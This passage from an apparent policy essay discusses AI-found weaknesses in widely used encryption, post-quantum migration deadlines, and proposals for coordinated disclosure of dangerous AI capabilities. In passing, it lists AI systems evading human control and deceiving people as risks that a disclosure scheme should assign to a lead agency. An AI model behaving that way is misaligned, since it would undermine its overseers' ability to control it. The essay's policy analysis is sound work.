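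The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so vendors can't patch them and the affected algorithms have to be replaced. A replacement was already available. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor had shown that a large quantum computer, if one could be built, would break the main methods for setting up secure connections. Cryptographers spent years designing methods to resist such a computer, and NIST, the American standards institute, published the first of these post-quantum standards in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the new standards don't share the weaknesses they found.

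Shor's result is a strong precedent for exposure hardening, arguably better than anything in the history of software flaws. He described an attack decades before anyone could carry it out, and the defense it prompted now helps against a different danger that nobody had predicted. But even with a head start of about 30 years, much of the world still hasn't installed that defense. The table's dates for national security suppliers, Google and federal agencies come from *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). The dates for Anthropic and OpenAI come from the joint statement, and the British date comes from *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

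| Who has to move, or plans to | Date |
|---|---|
| Suppliers of new US national security systems | From January 1, 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, for their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google | 2029 (set before the December announcement) |
| US federal agencies | 2030, brought forward from 2035 |
| Britain's highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |

Anthropic and OpenAI brought their date forward in response to the discovery. The December 2 announcement also prompted Google and Mozilla to speed up their own moves, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report. An executive order had moved the federal deadline months earlier. Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, kept its timetable. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid but he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit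 it. He also said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. NIST (2026) told organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with critical systems.

The dates matter even if nobody can use the weaknesses today, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them later. The NSA's advisory, quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, warns that adversaries are already collecting such material. This makes the timing condition stricter. If *L* is how long a message has to stay secret, defenders need

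*R* + *S* + *L* < *A*.

This is a version of a rule that cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed for quantum computers. Here *R* is zero because the standards exist. Suppose a hospital switches at the end of 2030 and its records must stay private for 20 years. Records it sends just before the switch are safe only if no eavesdropper has a practical attack before the end of 2050. A one-time banking code, which expires in minutes, needs protection only until the bank switches.

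### What can defenders do without the details?

Operators can do quite a lot with a vague warning about a weak cryptographic algorithm, because the advice is nearly the same whichever algorithm is weak. The NSA told them to list the algorithms they use, move to approved methods and decide what to do about equipment that can't be updated. They can do all of this without knowing how the attack works. A vague warning about an ordinary software flaw would be much less useful, since an administrator wouldn't know which program to fix.

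But details would help people decide what to replace first. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had been briefed, told people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves, the two families of methods behind most secure connections. Others tried to narrow it down, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected their guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be a way to attack a common size of elliptic curve with ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one particular curve was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which can fall well short of a practical attack.

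Withholding the name therefore left operators to plan from rumors that attackers could also read. Keeping it secret seems to offer little protection, because only a few such methods are in wide use and a capable intelligence agency would presumably be studying all of them. Rivals would still learn where to direct their computing power if the name were confirmed, so there was some reason to withhold it, but it is far more important to hide how the method was broken.

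Vagueness in the original announcement also caused a mistake that could have slowed the repair. One more sentence would have prevented it. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published separate research on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Otto presented the warning as a response to that research, so a reader could easily have concluded that the new standards were the problem and delayed adopting them. Whitehouse told journalists the next day that the warning and the research were unrelated, and Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed this on December 5.

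Soghoian also worries that frightened organizations will cause outages by rushing a change that needs years of planning and testing. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) found specialists advising people to stay calm but move quickly. That advice is sensible, but it is hard to turn into a schedule without knowing how long attackers will need.

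Nobody outside the briefings can estimate that time well. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and if they found the same ones, a third laboratory may soon find them too. Geo News reports that some estimates put Chinese AI only 90 days behind American AI. A gap measured on general tests may not hold for research mathematics, where a discovery can depend on one expert's idea. Still, 90 days is short compared with the time until every date in the table except the first.

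### Who receives a report, and who has to act?

The companies had to improvise much of this, although researchers had proposed a standing system two years earlier. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) adapts software disclosure to AI abilities that could seriously threaten public safety, such as helping novices make biological weapons or evading human control. A "finder", who might work for an AI company or independently, reports the ability to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator passes important reports to "defenders", mainly government agencies responsible for the area, along with companies that can help. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the ability becomes public.

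In one example, a model turns out before release to be very good at hacking. The government and the developer use it to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, roughly as Anthropic later did with companies in Project Glasswing. In the other, somebody improves a freely available biological design tool. No company can withdraw it, so governments track the field and gradually build countermeasures.

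The proposal is strongest in addressing the risk that nobody may be responsible for the defense, a problem that ordinary disclosure rarely faces. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that no agency was clearly responsible for newer risks such as deception by AI systems. They wanted the president or Congress to name a lead agency for each area, so that a report about persuasion, for example, would reach somebody who couldn't hand off responsibility for it. The DNA case suggests they were right to care about this, since the repair depended on identifiable people who could make it.

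The proposal is weaker on what counts as a reportable ability. Many of the experts interviewed for it complained that the definitions were too vague. As a result, cautious companies may send the coordinator too many trivial reports while others keep quiet about serious abilities. Much of the proposal also relied on reporting duties in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so a new system would need a new legal basis.

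Its seven recommendations also set no deadline for defenders and no penalty if they do nothing. Mandatory reporting puts pressure on the finder, but in software the most important pressure is on whoever has to make the repair. That pressure works because a vendor expects to suffer some of the harm from publication. An agency that receives a confidential report and doesn't act on it may suffer none.

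International commitments are even looser. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Incident alerts may also come too late for coordinated disclosure, because a dangerous ability found in testing hasn't yet caused an incident. The promise to share alerts also doesn't require recipients to build defenses.

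A coordinator can be powerful and have interests of its own, as in the cryptography case. Sources told Reuters that the NSA had asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI research on cryptography, and was considering rules that would give it a first look at significant findings. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports the agency's denial. OpenAI's Sam Altman thinks the government is entitled to decide who sees such work and when. Soghoian replied that foreign companies would do the research instead.

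A good reason to tell the government first is that it can quietly warn allies and critical industries. But the NSA also gathers intelligence by breaking encryption, so it has a reason to prefer that some weaknesses be repaired slowly. A finder who needs the agency's permission to publish can no longer put pressure on it. Soghoian wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to speak, and wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak publicly for the government. Then someone with no stake in the secrecy could at least check whether it was still justified.

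Purchasing rules are a more promising substitute for the threat of publication. From January 1, suppliers can't sell new products for US national security systems unless those products have quantum-resistant encryption. The rule sets a deadline, penalizes the companies that have to make the change, and gives attackers no new information. It doesn't cover hospitals with old equipment or suppliers with no government customers, so wider coverage would require legislation.

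A coordinator could also press organizations to act by publishing who had received a warning, when, and whether they had acted, while keeping the method secret. Congressional auditors' reports seem to have put similar pressure on the nuclear industry, though Project Zero's early announcements haven't visibly sped up repairs. For encryption, the list could show which banks, hospitals and agencies had switched to a safer system and which hadn't started. Attackers would also learn from it whose messages were still worth recording, so the coordinator might have to notify each organization privately before naming it.
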